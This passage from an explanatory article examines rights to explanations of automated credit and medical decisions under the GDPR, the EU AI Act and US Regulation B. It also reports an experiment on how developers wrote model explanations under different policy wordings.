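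Applicants can rarely check such an explanation. The Vienna court's expert had suggested giving CK a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could compare them with her own. Such a list could contain other people's data or trade secrets. The Court held that an organisation that objects for this reason must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot exclude trade secrets from the right altogether, as Austrian law generally did.

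According to the Court, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. They cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. But the legal test concerns the content and form of the explanation, not what a particular reader understood. A lender could use comprehension-test results to defend its notice, but the ruling does not require it to run such a test.

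### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. A decision is not fully automated if a loan officer considers the model's score along with other evidence and makes a real choice, but an officer's signature alone is not enough to exempt it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

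Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies to the AI uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness. People who consider that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender would have to say, for example, whether the loan officer could overrule the model's score and what else the officer considered, information that a counterfactual calculated from the model cannot provide.

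The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, it may therefore have little practical effect beside the GDPR. The right also leaves out most patients, because it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. AI that reads medical scans usually counts as high-risk under Annex I, as part of a medical device.

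*Article 13* is meant to help the organisation using a high-risk system. The developer must make the system transparent enough for that organisation to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions it can understand. AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the ways to comply. A chart would help only if loan officers could learn from the instructions what its numbers meant and which conclusions those numbers did not support.

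Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring understanding. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the risk of over-reliance, and override the system. But the article does not prescribe a test of whether they can do these things in practice. There is reason to want one, because clinicians have accepted a biased model's diagnoses even when heatmaps revealed the bias.

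The EU postponed much of this in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith notes that medical devices remain covered and have until 2 August 2028. The European Commission may limit some requirements for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection.

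It is less clear whether the right in Article 86 can already be used. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so the right formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A lender could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

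Even after that date, the amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, this could let a private lender keep an older credit model outside Article 86 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must still support their employees' AI literacy, but the law now states that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

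### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender to find the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. These averages are different baselines for an attribution and can produce different reasons.

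Suppose the invented lender's applicants average 45 points, while those who only just pass average 50, mainly because they earn more. The applicant who scored 31 would get these contributions:

| Comparison | Missed payments | Open loans | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −12 | −3 | +1 | −14 |
| Applicants who just passed | −13 | −1 | −5 | −19 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name missed payments and open loans under the first method, and missed payments and income under the second. Both notices would be lawful, but an applicant who received both might reasonably think one was wrong.

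The lender can therefore use an attribution method to select the reasons, but still has to state them, and a formula does not do this. A counterfactual may include a factor that was already in the applicant's favour. The redesigned notice shows which facts mattered most only in an optional section, so for American applicants the lender would have to move the main reasons to the front.

The required reasons can be very brief. According to the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A lender could comply by listing only "number of open loans", and the applicant would not know whether to have more loans or fewer.

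The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The 2022 circular said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that explanation methods often only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. The 2023 circular said that lenders cannot tick the nearest reason on the government's sample form if that reason does not reflect what the model used.

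The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. The circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it would remain without the circulars.

### What developers do with a policy

Most of these rules leave companies to work out what a clear explanation looks like. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether the wording of a policy affects what developers produce. They analysed the work of the 124 graduate students mentioned earlier, who had to explain a tool that nurses or volunteers would use to screen eye photographs in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

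The task took about eight hours and followed four hours of teaching on explanation and transparency. Each student submitted one global explanation, two local ones and an assessment of their own compliance, according to *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), a shorter paper on the same experiment.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to six groups of 17 to 26. Three groups received a short policy asking for plain language, clear explanations of results and the name of the organisation responsible. The other three received the same text plus a detailed list of requirements, such as describing the tool's limitations, the personal data it used and how to report harm. Within each version, one group read that the policy was meant to preserve people's dignity, another read that it was meant to help people work effectively with AI, and the third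 read no statement of purpose.

Of the explanations for individual results, 98% marked areas of the photograph. The researchers judged that about 88% of the explanations would make sense only to someone who knew machine learning. Many of these highlighted parts of the eye without explaining what the highlighting meant. The researchers judged that even an expert could not interpret 7% of the explanations, including one that printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

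No student's explanation complied fully with its policy, and the wording of the policy made little difference. Students in every group tended to report the model's accuracy, though only the detailed policy required it. Few named the organisation responsible, though the first sentence of every version of the policy required this. The detailed policy made students slightly more likely to describe the tool's limitations, and the stated purpose had no detectable effect. Students often claimed to have complied when they clearly had not.

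The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It compared 67 students who had the short policy with 57 who had the detailed one. If about half of one group met a requirement, the other group's rate would have to differ by around 25 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In a second experiment the next semester, the researchers gave 70 other students the detailed policy, told them to write for nurses and patients, and graded them on compliance. These students met most requirements more often than the first class did, but only 20% reported the personal data used and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm. Of the handouts for patients, 85.7% still required knowledge of machine learning.

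Grading did improve one aspect of quality. More students explained how the tool fitted into a patient's care, especially in the handbooks for nurses, although 24.3% of those handbooks and 78.6% of the patient handouts still failed to do so. The two classes also differed in that only the second was told who its readers were. But one result suggests that the grading mattered. The second policy did not ask for the name of the organisation responsible, and this was one of the few items on which compliance did not rise.

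### A readable sentence can still mislead

The detailed policy required language that an American eighth-grader, aged about 13 or 14, could read. Only four of the explanations for individual patients passed. The researchers measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A reading-grade formula is a poor measure of understanding. Nahar and colleagues praise a handout that begins "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." That sentence has 10 words and 25 syllables, so it scores about grade 18, largely because of the disease's name. The handout then explains the condition and tells the patient to seek urgent care. By contrast, "Your open loans took three points off your score" scores grade 1, though applicants could easily misread it as advice to change the number of loans. A law that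 relied on this formula would favor the second sentence over the first.

### How far the student results apply

Students are a reasonable stand-in for junior developers. In the course as a whole, 63% had experience in data science and 29% had worked in industry. They had also just had lessons on explanation, which many professionals never get. But a company that makes medical devices would normally have doctors, designers and compliance staff, and it would face fines or lost sales rather than a lower grade. The experiment is therefore better evidence about developers working alone than about regulated companies.

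The study also had researchers judge whether the explanations were meaningful, rather than patients or nurses, who were the most important readers. Two raters agreed closely on a sample of 40, and the researchers had interviewed patients and medical staff beforehand. They acknowledge that their expertise may have made them stricter than ordinary users. Still, few patients are likely to have understood an unlabelled heatmap or a confusion matrix, a table of a model's right and wrong answers.

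### Possible remedies

Requiring user testing would most directly address the gap in all these laws. The EU already requires medicine manufacturers to consult patients on the leaflet in the box. Official guidance describes a test that the leaflet passes if at least 81% of participants can find and understand each important point. The test typically involves about 20 people, so most lenders could afford one.

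A test for explanations would also need questions that the notice cannot answer. Regulators would have to set some of them, because companies could otherwise choose easy ones. The student experiment does not show whether such a requirement would work. The detailed policy required evidence that the documentation was effective, but the students had no patients or nurses to test it on.

Templates are cheaper and would help companies that have no designers. The medical professionals whom Nahar and colleagues consulted preferred much less information than most students gave. A template for patients could contain the result, the personal data used, what to do next and whom to contact. Official guidance can also help, such as the manual for businesses on Article 86 published by Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium). Companies may fill in a template without checking whether it fits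 their model, a risk the US regulator warned about in 2023. A template works best for the parts of an explanation that are the same for everyone, but the reasons for a particular refusal still have to come from the model.

Training might help developers notice what their readers do not know. Nahar and colleagues suggest that students revise their explanations after criticism and practise on people playing patients, as medical students do. They also suggest using language models as critics, though they found the models unreliable for part of their own analysis. A few students wrote good explanations after the same lessons as everyone else, so the task is possible. But the researchers did not test any of this training, and a developer who has learned to think about patients can still misjudge what they will understand.

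A right to contest a decision can help even people who do not understand the model. For many fully automated decisions, the GDPR lets people ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and challenge the result. An applicant who sees a missed payment that never happened can object without knowing how much it lowered their score. The right is less useful against a fault that the applicant cannot see, such as a model that gives lower scores to everyone in a neighbourhood. Contesting a decision can also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information about the refusal of her €10 contract, and the case was still in the courts in 2025. Most refused applicants would give up long before that, which is another reason to let them correct facts from the notice itself.
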